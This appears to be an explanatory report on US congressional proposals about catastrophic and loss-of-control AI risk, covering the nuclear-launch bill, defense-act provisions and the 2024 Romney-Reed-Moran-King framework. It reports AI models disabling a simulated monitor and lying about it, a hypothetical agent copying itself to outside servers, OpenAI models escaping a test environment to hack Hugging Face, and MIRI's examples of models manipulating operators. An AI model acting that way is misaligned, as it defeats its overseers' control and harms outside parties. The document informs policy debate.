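# Members of Congress focused on catastrophic and loss-of-control AI risk

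## What Congress can do about extreme AI risk, and how the issue reached it

Since 2023, a few US senators and representatives have tried to pass laws to prevent the worst outcomes of advanced artificial intelligence. Some fear that people will use AI to build weapons or attack power grids, while others fear that AI systems will stop obeying the people who run them. Their proposals range from a rule that would keep AI from launching nuclear weapons to a ban on building AI that exceeds human ability. The most ambitious proposals have not come close to passing. According to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), no safety bill had a critical mass of support in mid-September 2026, and neither party had settled on a plan.

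Congress can forbid particular uses of AI, or require companies to test their systems, publish safety plans and keep a working off switch. It can also give a federal agency the power to inspect companies and issue orders to them. Committees can hold hearings, which don't change the law but put testimony on the public record.

Far more members have voiced worry about AI than have worked on a remedy. Those focused on extreme risk have sponsored legislation or led hearings about it. In the Senate, they include Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, who ran hearings together in 2023 and later wrote a bill on testing advanced AI. Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, sponsored the proposed ban. In the House, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, sponsored the nuclear-launch bill and later joined Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, in sponsoring a bill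 on shutting AI systems down. (A different Moran, Senator Jerry Moran of Kansas, helped write a 2024 outline for AI oversight.) Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have a bill on the companies that build the most capable models.

Voicing concern about AI risk is not enough to count a member as focused on it. Senator Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, disputed President Trump's description of AI danger as a "hoax" in September 2026, but he wanted the industry to work out its own rules before Congress codified any. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, are harder to classify because they were negotiating their own bill in September but had not released it.

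### The terms

Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI contributes to harm on a very large scale, such as mass deaths or the failure of critical infrastructure. A cyberattack planned with AI that cut off a whole region's electricity in winter would qualify, but a chatbot's bad medical advice to one patient would not, even if it seriously harmed the patient. Each bill sets its own definition of catastrophic risk.

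Misuse is harm done by people who use an AI system as a tool, such as a novice who makes a pathogen with a chatbot's guidance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, reports that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. It remains hard to assess how far the difficulty of getting materials would still stop a novice. The evidence on cyberattacks is firmer, since criminals and state-linked groups already use AI in their operations.

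Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the intentions of its developers or users and they cannot reliably correct or stop it. For example, a company might give a long assignment to an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own. The agent might then disable its monitoring software and copy itself to outside servers, leaving engineers unable to shut it off. Researchers have seen crude forms of some of these behaviors in laboratories. In one experiment, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated monitoring system and then made false statements about what they had done.

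The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a stricter definition, which covers only cases where regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* uses a similar test, "no clear path to regaining control", but also counts cases where people passively hand over control without any machine resisting them.

Misuse and loss of control call for different laws. In a case of misuse, the AI system does what a dangerous user wants. A law can keep the capability away from that user through limits on access, filters on dangerous requests, or tests for weapons knowledge before a model goes on sale. With loss of control, the developer itself may be unable to govern what it has built, and screening customers doesn't address that. A law would have to cover how the company contains and monitors a model during development, whether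 it can turn the model off, and perhaps whether it should build the model at all. A rule that applies only when a product goes on sale would come too late for a model that escapes during testing.

Misuse and loss of control can overlap, since a person could deliberately instruct an AI system to evade human control. More often, researchers worry about misalignment, in which a system pursues goals its makers did not intend. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot, because it had learned to reach that location rather than to collect the coin.

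Some proposals in Congress address the misuse of AI, and others address loss of control. The 2024 outline by Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King addressed the use of AI to make weapons and mount cyberattacks. Lieu and Nathaniel Moran's 2026 bill names loss of control as an emergency that could justify a shutdown order. Federal work on AI risk has focused more on misuse. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing office, concentrates on cybersecurity and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, whereas South Korea's AI safety institute has loss of control in its mandate, according to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026).

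That paper also gives legislators a reason for caution, because its review of the evidence found loss-of-control scenarios only weakly plausible, but it recommends continued monitoring. Expert views range from finding such scenarios implausible to considering human extinction a real possibility. A severe case would require a system able to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gives it the opportunity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that AI systems lacked the necessary abilities, but it drew on evidence published before December 2025. The Singapore document, from August 2026, describes early signs that highly autonomous, goal-directed systems are "an imminent concern".

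A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and a frontier developer is a company that builds such models. Claude Fable 5 was a frontier model when Anthropic released it in June 2026. Because the label depends on the date, a law needs a way to define which models it covers.

Many drafters use a compute threshold, a legal cut-off based on the number of calculations used to train a model. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, for example, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A data center with 100,000 chips, each performing a quadrillion calculations per second, would need just under two weeks to do that many. The threshold is appealing because a company can estimate the number before training begins, and because it spares small firms and universities. But the number is only a stand-in for danger. By early 2026, much of the improvement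 in AI was coming from refinements after initial training and from extra computing power used when a model runs. A count of training operations does not include the computing used when a model runs.

### How a bill becomes law

A member who introduces a bill is its sponsor, and members who add their names are cosponsors. The chamber then refers the bill to a committee with authority over the subject. Senate AI bills often go to the Commerce Committee, which oversees the Commerce Department, including the government's AI testers. The committee can hold hearings, amend the bill at a session called a markup, and vote to send it to the full chamber. The committee can also take no action, which is how most bills end. A long list of cosponsors shows support but does not force a vote.

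A bill needs a simple majority to pass the House, where the majority party's leaders largely decide which bills come up. Passing a bill is harder in the Senate, where most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to agree to end debate before the final vote, so a party with a narrow majority needs votes from the other party. The Senate can also pass a measure by unanimous consent, without a recorded vote, but a single senator can block this by objecting. Both chambers must pass the same text, which the president can then sign or veto. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber.

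Sponsors who cannot get a vote on their bill often try to add its text to a larger one, usually the National Defense Authorization Act. Congress passes this defense bill every year, and few members want to vote against it. This route suits AI proposals that touch on weapons or national security, but a handful of negotiators can drop a provision late in the process without a public vote on it.

Preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter, comes up in nearly every negotiation over AI. Technology companies generally prefer one national rule to many state ones. Some safety advocates fear that Congress will cancel stronger state laws and put little in their place. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, opposes preemption if the federal standard is too weak. A sponsor who includes preemption in a bill can therefore gain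 some votes and lose others.

A Congress lasts two years, and any bill that has not passed by the end lapses, so its sponsor has to reintroduce it and start over. Thune and Klobuchar took an AI accountability bill through committee in the Congress that ended in January 2025, and the bill they were negotiating in September 2026 built on it. Any AI bills still unfinished when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse too.

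### How the issue reached Congress

- May to July 2023: OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee led by Blumenthal and Hawley, and two weeks later hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In July the same subcommittee heard from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio.
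- October 2023: Leading AI scientists posted a joint warning, which the journal *Science* later published. There Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, treated malicious use and an irreversible loss of human control as separate dangers, and wrote that existing policies "barely address autonomous systems".
- June 12, 2026: The Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, barring foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality and shut off access for everyone until July 1, the day after the government lifted the controls, as the company recounted in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).
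- July 2026: Two OpenAI models left the closed environment in which the company was testing their hacking skills and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI acknowledged its models' role on July 21.
- September 2026: Jacob Coxon, a researcher, announced his resignation from Anthropic. One of his reasons, he said, was that AI's own builders sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the decade is out. AI-related stocks fell worldwide on September 14 after heads of some of the largest AI companies called for slower development, according to Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters story.
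- November 3, 2026: Democrats won both chambers of Congress. They take control in January 2027.

The export controls were a response to possible misuse. According to Anthropic, in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that let the model find software flaws and demonstrate how to exploit them. The Associated Press, in ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), called the controls the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced models. They required no new vote in Congress. Ten days earlier, Trump had signed an order setting up voluntary government checks of new models before release. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but objected to how it had done so. It asked for the process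 to be set by statute, which only Congress can write, and to be "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

No outside user had turned the models against Hugging Face. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment, launched their own hack* (2026) reported that OpenAI called the incident the first known autonomous AI cyberattack and that one of the two models was not yet on the market. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reported that observers went further, calling it the first real case of loss of control. Whether they were right depends on how loss of control is defined. The models plainly acted against their developer's intentions. But the immediate damage was limited, and within days of Hugging Face's disclosure OpenAI had identified the models as its own and was investigating with Hugging Face. The incident therefore fell well short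 of a loss of control that could not be reversed.

Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced their shutdown bill on July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement. Bills of that kind usually take longer than two days to write, so the incident probably drew attention to the bill rather than prompting it. Coxon's resignation supplied no new technical evidence, but it forced party leaders to take a position on extinction, and Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson publicly opposed new rules.

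The election changes who decides what comes to a vote. Mesa (2026) reported in *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* that Democrats flipped seven Republican seats to reach at least 54 in the Senate, and that the Associated Press estimated they would finish with about 255 of the 435 seats in the House. CBS News' *Democrats win majority in the Senate, flipping control of upper chamber* (2026) also projected the change in the Senate. Democrats would have a comfortable majority in the House, but with 54 Senate seats they would still need six Republicans to end debate on most bills.

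Passing a bill over a veto would take many more votes. On election night Trump promised to veto legislation from a Democratic Congress, according to MPR News' *Democrats win the U.S. House and take unified control of Congress* (2026). If every member votes, an override takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, which on those seat counts would have to include about 13 Republican senators and 35 Republican representatives. The Senate's AI negotiators will also change roles. Thune will no longer set the schedule, and Cruz will lose the Commerce Committee chair, for which Cantwell is next in line. Klobuchar, the leading Democrat in the talks, was elected governor of Minnesota and is leaving the Senate.

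## The bill to keep AI from launching nuclear weapons

In April 2023, a few weeks before Altman's Senate testimony, four members of Congress introduced a bill to keep AI from launching nuclear weapons. Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, sponsored it in the Senate, with Elizabeth Warren, Jeff Merkley and Bernie Sanders as cosponsors. Ted Lieu, who later sponsored a bill on shutting AI systems down, introduced it in the House with Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, and Ken Buck, a Colorado Republican who left Congress in 2024. All the Republican support was in the House. *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), an entry in the American Institute of Physics' tracker of science bills, lists 5 Republican and 20 Democratic cosponsors there.

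In their announcement, reprinted by the local news site Framingham Source, the sponsors presented the bill as protection against "any future change in policy" that would let AI decide to launch nuclear weapons. They did not accuse the Pentagon of planning such a change. Lieu argued that nobody knew where such a fast-moving technology would lead, and that Congress owed future generations some foresight. Buck accepted that AI had proper military uses, but thought it "reckless" to use it to deploy nuclear weapons without a human chain of command. The danger they described is a kind of loss of control in which officials give AI the authority to launch, so it does not have to escape their control.

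### What the text would do

The *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023* is five pages long and consists mainly of nine findings, followed by a single binding rule one sentence long. Most of the findings concern rules and promises that already existed. The sponsors cited the Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which keeps a human "in the loop" on nuclear decisions, and a February 2023 State Department declaration urging other countries to keep human control too. They also cited the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up. The Commission wanted the United States to affirm publicly that only humans can authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China. Other findings draw on the law of war and on a Human Rights Watch report, which argued that robots lack the compassion and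 judgment to treat people humanely. One describes the effects of a large nuclear war, including millions of deaths and the failure of agriculture.

The bill then includes a "sense of Congress," a formal opinion without legal force, that AI should not make any decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

The bill's binding provision would bar spending federal money, in any fiscal year, on using an autonomous weapons system that lacks meaningful human control to launch a nuclear weapon or to select or engage targets for a launch. Congress often restrains the military this way because the Constitution gives it control over federal spending, and officials who spend money despite such a ban break the law. The ban has no exceptions, and the president could not waive it.

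Two definitions determine how far the ban reaches. The first, of an autonomous weapons system, comes from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. It covers systems that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The bill adopts the directive as it stands on the day of enactment, so the Pentagon could not later narrow the ban by rewriting its definition. The second definition, of meaningful human control, requires a human to control both which targets the system selects and attacks and when, where and how it is used.

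The bill would not apply to AI software that only recommends a nuclear strike. Suppose satellites detect what may be missiles flying toward the United States, and the software classifies the signals as an attack and recommends a strike on six enemy bases. The president reads the recommendation and gives the order, and officers carry it out. The software is not an autonomous weapons system, because it cannot fire anything. If engineers had instead connected it to the missiles, and it picked the six bases and launched without waiting for anyone, the bill would forbid the government to spend money on using it, because no human would control the targets or the timing.

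In a harder case between these two, the software might draw up the target list and leave the president a few minutes to approve or reject it. The spending ban mentions target selection, but it applies only to autonomous weapons systems, which by definition can select a target and attack it. A program that selects targets and waits for a human to fire arguably falls outside the ban. Even if the ban did apply, it would be unclear whether a hurried approval counts as human control, because the bill sets no minimum for the time or information the human must have.

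The bill also does not cover early warning or any advice that AI gives the president, which makes it narrower than the policy it was supposed to put into law. The Nuclear Posture Review requires a human in the loop for actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions. The sponsors quoted that language in their findings, but their ban covers only the executing. Leaving out the informing matters because a false alarm can lead a human to make the wrong decision. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles that did not exist, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false. If an AI system had rated the alarm as highly reliable, an officer might have found it harder to doubt. A president who acted on such a warning would still have had full formal control under the bill.

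The bill also doesn't cover development. It bans spending money to "use" an autonomous system, so the Pentagon could still research or even build one.

### Whether a law was needed

The main objection was that the Pentagon already followed this rule. Senior military leaders said so in 2023, Kasperowicz reported for Fox News in *Lawmakers rattled by AI-launched nukes, demand ‘human control’ in defense policy bill*. Ian Stewart of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies called the risk "generally overplayed" in Thalen's *Lawmakers introduce legislation to prevent AI from launching a nuke*. Nina Schick, a writer on generative AI, supported the bill but wanted less focus on robots and more on the AI products already reaching hundreds of millions of people.

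The sponsors answered that a policy can change without a vote in Congress, and later events support them on this point. On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, according to *The NDAA*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026). The directive also lets the deputy secretary of defense waive its review process for autonomous weapons for urgent military need. In a January 2026 memo on AI strategy, Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

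None of this shows that anyone in the government wants a machine to launch nuclear weapons. As Basumallik and colleagues describe them, the order and the memo concern military AI in general. NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI* reported that Vice President JD Vance, in a 2026 speech at the Air Force Academy, told graduates to be "jealous and selfish" about their role as decision makers. But in 2019 two American defense scholars, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, proposed an automated nuclear response system, arguing that faster weapons might leave a president too little time to decide. If warning times keep shrinking, a future administration could find that argument attractive, and a policy document would not stop it from adopting such a system.

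Stewart also saw a diplomatic benefit, because a considered American approach might persuade adversaries to adopt similar policies. The record so far suggests that this doesn't require a statute. President Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed in Lima in November 2024 on the need for human control over nuclear decisions, although Congress had passed nothing on the subject by then.

The bill is aimed at the officials who would connect AI to the missiles. Thalen joked at the end of his article that an AI system that had escaped control would be unlikely to respect the will of Congress, but that matters less if officials never make the connection. The arms-control group Council for a Livable World endorsed the bill on similar grounds, as a way to reduce the risk of a launch by mistake.

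### What became law

ProPublica's *S.1394* (2023) shows that the Senate referred Markey's version of the bill to the Armed Services Committee on May 1, 2023, and lists no later action. LegiScan's *US SB1394* (2023) shows that the House sent its version to the Armed Services and Foreign Affairs committees. Both versions lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

Lieu had already offered an amendment to the annual defense bill in 2023 on human control of nuclear launches, and it drew support from both parties. It does not seem to have become law, because the advocacy group Encode wrote at the end of 2024 that there had been "zero laws governing AI use in nuclear weapons systems" before that year's defense act. Encode's *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* credited Markey, Lieu and Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, with getting the new provision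 passed. Encode had worked on the text with the Armed Services committees, so it had a stake in presenting the result as a success.

The provision is Section 1638 of the defense act for fiscal 2025, reproduced in full in *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. In the first part, Congress said AI could strengthen early-warning networks and strategic communications, and improve planning and the modeling of weapons. It also urged particular care that AI not make the country's most critical strategic assets easier to compromise. In the second part, it declared a policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". Those safeguards include checking that orders come from the command authorities, and "requiring positive human actions" to carry out the president's decisions on nuclear weapons. A positive action is something a person must do, such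 as turning a key, so a launch cannot happen just because nobody stopped it.

Section 1638 is legally much weaker than the 2023 bill. It doesn't prohibit any spending or define its terms, and the word "should" makes it guidance. The Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* described the provision as directing that nuclear weapons stay under "meaningful human control", but the enacted text doesn't contain that phrase. Encode went further and described final authorization as remaining "firmly under human control", which the law states only as a goal.

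Section 1638 covers more subject matter than the bill, though. It applies to any military use of AI that could weaken nuclear safeguards, whether or not an autonomous weapon is involved. A program that wrongly accepted a forged launch order would violate the policy, but the 2023 bill might not have covered it. But Congress welcomed AI for early warning in the act, and a bill that banned that use would probably have lost votes.

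Congress already sets binding rules on nuclear weapons. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?*, every defense act since fiscal 2017 has barred the Air Force from deploying fewer than 400 intercontinental missiles, and the fiscal 2026 act made that minimum permanent. The overview mentions no limit in the 2026 act on AI in launch decisions.

In March 2026, after a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over ethical limits on military use of the company's AI, Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the AI Guardrails Act. The bill would legally bar the Pentagon from using AI to launch or detonate nuclear weapons. According to the *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) from her office, only the commander in chief could make that decision.

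Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, proposed broader limits on June 2. Her bill would forbid the military to use AI to select nuclear targets or launch nuclear weapons, as her office explained in *Gillibrand Introduces Groundbreaking New Bill To Regulate The Pentagon’s Use Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). AI used elsewhere in nuclear command and control would need written approval from an undersecretary of defense or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Her bill therefore covers software that chooses targets but cannot fire and AI that supports the people giving the orders, both of which the 2023 bill left unclear or omitted.

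On June 10, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defense bill for fiscal 2027 that would prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The committee did not adopt Gillibrand's ban on AI in nuclear targeting, but its draft would still go further than Section 1638 because it contains an outright prohibition. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) traces that prohibition to the 2023 proposal by Markey, Lieu, Beyer and Buck. Most of the surrounding language came from a bill that Democrats Jack Reed of Rhode Island and Chris Coons of Delaware had introduced on June 8.

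The committee's Republican majority accepted the language into the base text, the version to which members offer amendments. Slotkin told NOTUS that this was a sign of bipartisan agreement, since nothing controversial would have been included. That is good evidence of agreement on the committee, but both chambers still have to agree on the final act. The House passed its own version in July by 216 votes to 212, mainly along party lines, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NDAA advances on party lines with nuclear amendments attached* (2026). On autonomous weapons in general, the House committee's draft would require less than the Senate's. It would give the Pentagon a year to update its own policy, while the Senate draft sets out many of the rules itself.

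The question was still open in the autumn. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the two bills in mid-October, still using the committee's version of the Senate text. A week later, the Center for American Progress urged Congress to keep strong limits in the final act in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

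### Other measures on extreme risk in the defense bill

The defense act for fiscal 2026 contained nearly two dozen AI provisions, by Basumallik and colleagues' count. But negotiators also leave out many AI proposals. National Law Review's *Key Provisions on Artificial Intelligence in Fiscal Year 2025 NDAA* (2025) noted that many AI bills were left out of the 2024 compromise, which had looked like their last chance in that Congress. A year later, negotiators dropped an attempt to preempt state AI laws shortly before the final bill passed. Two measures on extreme risk did get through, and both call for the government to study the danger and plan for it.

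The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act became law in December 2022 as part of the defense act for fiscal 2023. Rob Portman, an Ohio Republican, and Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, wrote it when they were the senior members of the Senate Homeland Security Committee. They introduced it in June 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared, and AI was only one of their concerns. The act covers pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid impacts and other threats to civilization, including dangers from emerging technologies. It requires the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to assess the risks these threats pose over the next 30 years and to plan how to meet people's basic needs after a catastrophe.

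The main public result so far is an assessment that the research organization RAND prepared for the department and published in October 2024. RAND examined six hazards, including AI, and concluded that global catastrophic risk had been rising and would probably keep rising over the next decade. The act gives the government no power over AI developers, so any effect on AI depends on what officials and legislators do with the findings.

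The second measure deals with AI directly. In July 2025 Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, introduced a bill to create a Pentagon steering committee on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can match or exceed human ability at any intellectual task. AIP's entry on the bill lists one cosponsor, a Democrat. The House had a similar provision in its defense bill, and negotiators combined the two into Section 1535 of the defense act for fiscal 2026, according to *Five AI policy wins in the NDAA* by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that says it helped shape both versions. Trump signed the act in December 2025.

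Section 1535 created the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, co-chaired by the deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The committee must forecast how advanced AI may develop and write a policy for adopting and governing it, including systems that approach or achieve AGI. Its strategy must include safeguards that keep humans in charge of appropriate decisions and prevent misuse. It must also study how adversaries are pursuing AGI and how the United States could counter them. The committee is therefore supposed to help the military adopt advanced AI and to limit the dangers of doing so, but the act does not specify which takes priority when the two conflict.

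Congress gave the committee no budget or staff of its own and requires it to meet only once every three months. Depending on when it started, it might meet three or four times before its report is due. Basumallik and colleagues worry that its senior members will delegate the work to subordinates, who might write a report that satisfies the law but avoids the hard disagreements.

The deadline for setting up the committee was April 1, 2026. By June 30, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public sign that it existed or had met, although the law doesn't require the Pentagon to announce either. Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had asked Hegseth in March for a staff briefing on the plans, emphasizing competition with China. The steering committee's report is due on January 31, 2027. The committee dissolves 11 months later, with no further reports required.

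## The 2024 Romney–Reed–Moran–King framework

In April 2024, a year after the nuclear-launch bill was introduced, Senators Mitt Romney (R-Utah), Jack Reed (D-Rhode Island), Jerry Moran (R-Kansas) and Angus King (I-Maine) proposed federal oversight of the companies that build the most capable AI models. They wanted to stop terrorists and hostile governments from using such models to make weapons or mount cyberattacks. Their proposal was a framework, which outlined what a law should contain but was not a bill. In December they and a fifth senator turned it into a bill, which lapsed about two weeks later when that Congress ended.

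### Why the senators wrote

Romney was the senior Republican on the Senate Homeland Security subcommittee on emerging threats. In September 2023 he and its chair, Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, held a hearing on the dangers of AI and other new technologies. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security & Governmental Affairs published his remarks in *Romney Leads Senate Hearing on Addressing Potential Threats Posed by AI*. He told the witnesses that for him the frightening side of AI "has the edge" over the benefits. He also doubted that senators could work out the safeguards themselves, because 76-year-olds like him could barely use their smartphones. He said a chief executive facing such threats would put someone in charge and let them hire experts on each one. He asked whether that job should go to the Department of Homeland Security, which he thought already had too much to do,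 or to a new agency.

Reed chaired the Armed Services Committee, and King chaired its subcommittee on strategic forces, which handles nuclear weapons. King also co-chaired the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress set up to plan the country's cyber defenses. Moran sat on the Commerce Committee. These posts help explain why the four senators treated AI mainly as a weapons problem.

They addressed their proposal to the leaders of the Senate's AI working group: Democratic Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, Democrat Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, Republican Todd Young of Indiana, and Mike Rounds, who later wrote the bill on a Pentagon AGI committee. The working group had heard from more than 150 experts in the autumn of 2023 and was preparing advice for the Senate's committees. Senator Angus King's office included the letter in *King, Colleagues Unveil Bipartisan Framework to Identify, Minimize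 Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2024). The four senators accepted that AI threatened privacy, elections and jobs, but wanted any comprehensive plan to cover catastrophic weapons risks as well.

Most of the senators' evidence was warnings from officials and scientists. Rick Stevens of Argonne National Laboratory had told another Senate committee that "a small group working in secret" with powerful enough AI could develop a new chemical, biological or cyber threat. In one experiment, testers had persuaded a language model to explain how to build a dirty bomb, a device that spreads radioactive material. The senators conceded that a dedicated person could already find much of this information online. They worried that AI would collect it in one tool that people without training could use.

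President Biden's Executive Order 14110, from October 2023, already required developers to report their largest models to the Commerce Department. But a president can revoke an executive order without Congress, so the senators also wanted a "permanent framework". President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

### What the framework would require

AGORA's *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) reproduces the two-page proposal. The proposal names four threats: biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear.

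The framework would cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the compute threshold in Biden's order, if they were either general-purpose or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development. The senators said they were aiming at models that did not exist yet. They wanted regular reviews of the threshold, and sponsors of later bills have had to ask whether a compute threshold still covers the most powerful models.

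Because a model must meet both conditions to be covered, a small model built only for biology would be exempt even if it could help design a dangerous virus. The exemption spares most university laboratories but leaves a gap in protection against biological weapons.

The framework's first duties would fall on companies that sell or rent large amounts of computing power for AI. They would have to report large purchases or heavy use to a federal oversight body and check who their customers were, particularly foreign ones. Because training a frontier model takes so much computing power, these records could reveal a project that its developer had not reported to the government.

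The developer would have to notify the oversight body before training the model. It would then have to build in safeguards against the four dangers and follow cybersecurity standards to prevent theft or leaks of the model. The framework leaves open whether the developer would also have to report on these steps, and it gives the oversight body no explicit power to stop a training run.

The developer would need a license before releasing the model. Officials would evaluate only whether the model had sufficient safeguards against the four dangers, so they could not deny a license over issues such as political bias or copyright disputes.

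Licenses would come in tiers. A model that gave a would-be poisoner no more help than a chemistry textbook might qualify for open-source release, which lets anyone download and modify it. If a model could diagnose a failed attempt to make a nerve agent, the government might allow its sale only to vetted customers. The tiers matter because a developer can cut off a customer who uses its model over the internet but cannot recall downloaded copies.

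### Who would be in charge

The framework offers four answers to the question Romney asked at his hearing. The senators briefly described the options' strengths but did not discuss their drawbacks.

One option was a new body drawn from several agencies, modeled on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases of American companies for security risks. It could combine the government's knowledge of pathogens, nuclear materials and computer networks, which is spread across departments. But agencies that share a decision can delay it or blame each other for the result, and Romney had wanted one person or office to be responsible.

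The Commerce Department could start work sooner because it already contains the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards, and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls. However, most NIST standards are voluntary. The department also exists to promote American business, so its officials might hesitate to block a leading company's product.

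In making their case for the Energy Department, the senators cited its national laboratories, its experience with high-performance computing and its long practice in handling classified nuclear information. Its staff could test a model's knowledge of weapons without first learning the secrets, but they have much less experience deciding which commercial software may be sold. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal later chose the department for the testing program in their 2025 bill, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

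Finally, Congress could create a new agency, on the grounds that the risks of frontier models do not fit neatly within any existing agency's responsibilities. A new agency would have a single mission, but it would need to hire its entire staff and compete with AI companies for scientists while the models kept improving.

Whichever option Congress chose, the senators wanted the body to employ AI scientists alongside weapons and security specialists. They also wanted it to study new risks and report on them to Congress.

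### What the comments said

Senator Jack Reed's office said in *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* that the senators were inviting comments until May 17, 2024.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies the dangers of smarter-than-human AI, replied to the proposal in *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024). MIRI praised the framework but objected that it dealt only with misuse. It argued that a highly capable system could also cause a catastrophe in the hands of well-meaning people, because developers understand little about how their models work inside and cannot predict how they will behave in new situations. Its examples included a model that attacks other computers to gain resources, copies itself out of its developer's control, or manipulates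 its operators.

MIRI therefore wanted the government to require tests for this kind of behavior, starting during training, when a dangerous model might already cause harm. It also wanted security standards designed both to keep thieves out and to keep a model from escaping.

The framework's text supports this criticism. Since the evaluation could consider only the four named dangers, a model that had repeatedly evaded its operators could still qualify for a license if it had good safeguards against helping with weapons or cyberattacks. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face also supports MIRI's point about timing, because one of the two OpenAI models escaped before the framework would have required a license for it. The framework's security standards might have helped, as MIRI acknowledged, because measures against theft also make it harder for a model to copy itself elsewhere.

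Part of the practical argument for the senators' narrower scope came from MIRI's own letter. Testing for misuse means finding out what a person can get a model to do, while testing for autonomy requires establishing the full range of what the model can do, which researchers had no reliable way to measure in 2024. MIRI thought this difficulty called for more research and did not justify leaving the risk out. The senators could have partly addressed the risk by requiring developers to report escape attempts or other signs of trouble, which would not have depended on a perfect test.

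MIRI's other recommendations exposed smaller gaps:

- The computing power needed to reach a given ability was halving about every eight months, so MIRI expected the threshold to need lowering. At that rate, a developer could match a 10^26-operation model two years later with an eighth of the computing. The senators had already promised regular reviews, but had not said who could change the number.
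- Companies should not grade their own safety work, MIRI argued, so the framework should explicitly require outside audits. The senators had written that developers would "undergo evaluation", which suggests an outside examiner without naming one.
- Developers often train a finished model to refuse dangerous requests, and anyone who can download the model can cheaply undo that training. MIRI wanted the government to judge openly released models as if they had no such protection. The framework does not address this, although its tiers would reserve open release for models with low risk.

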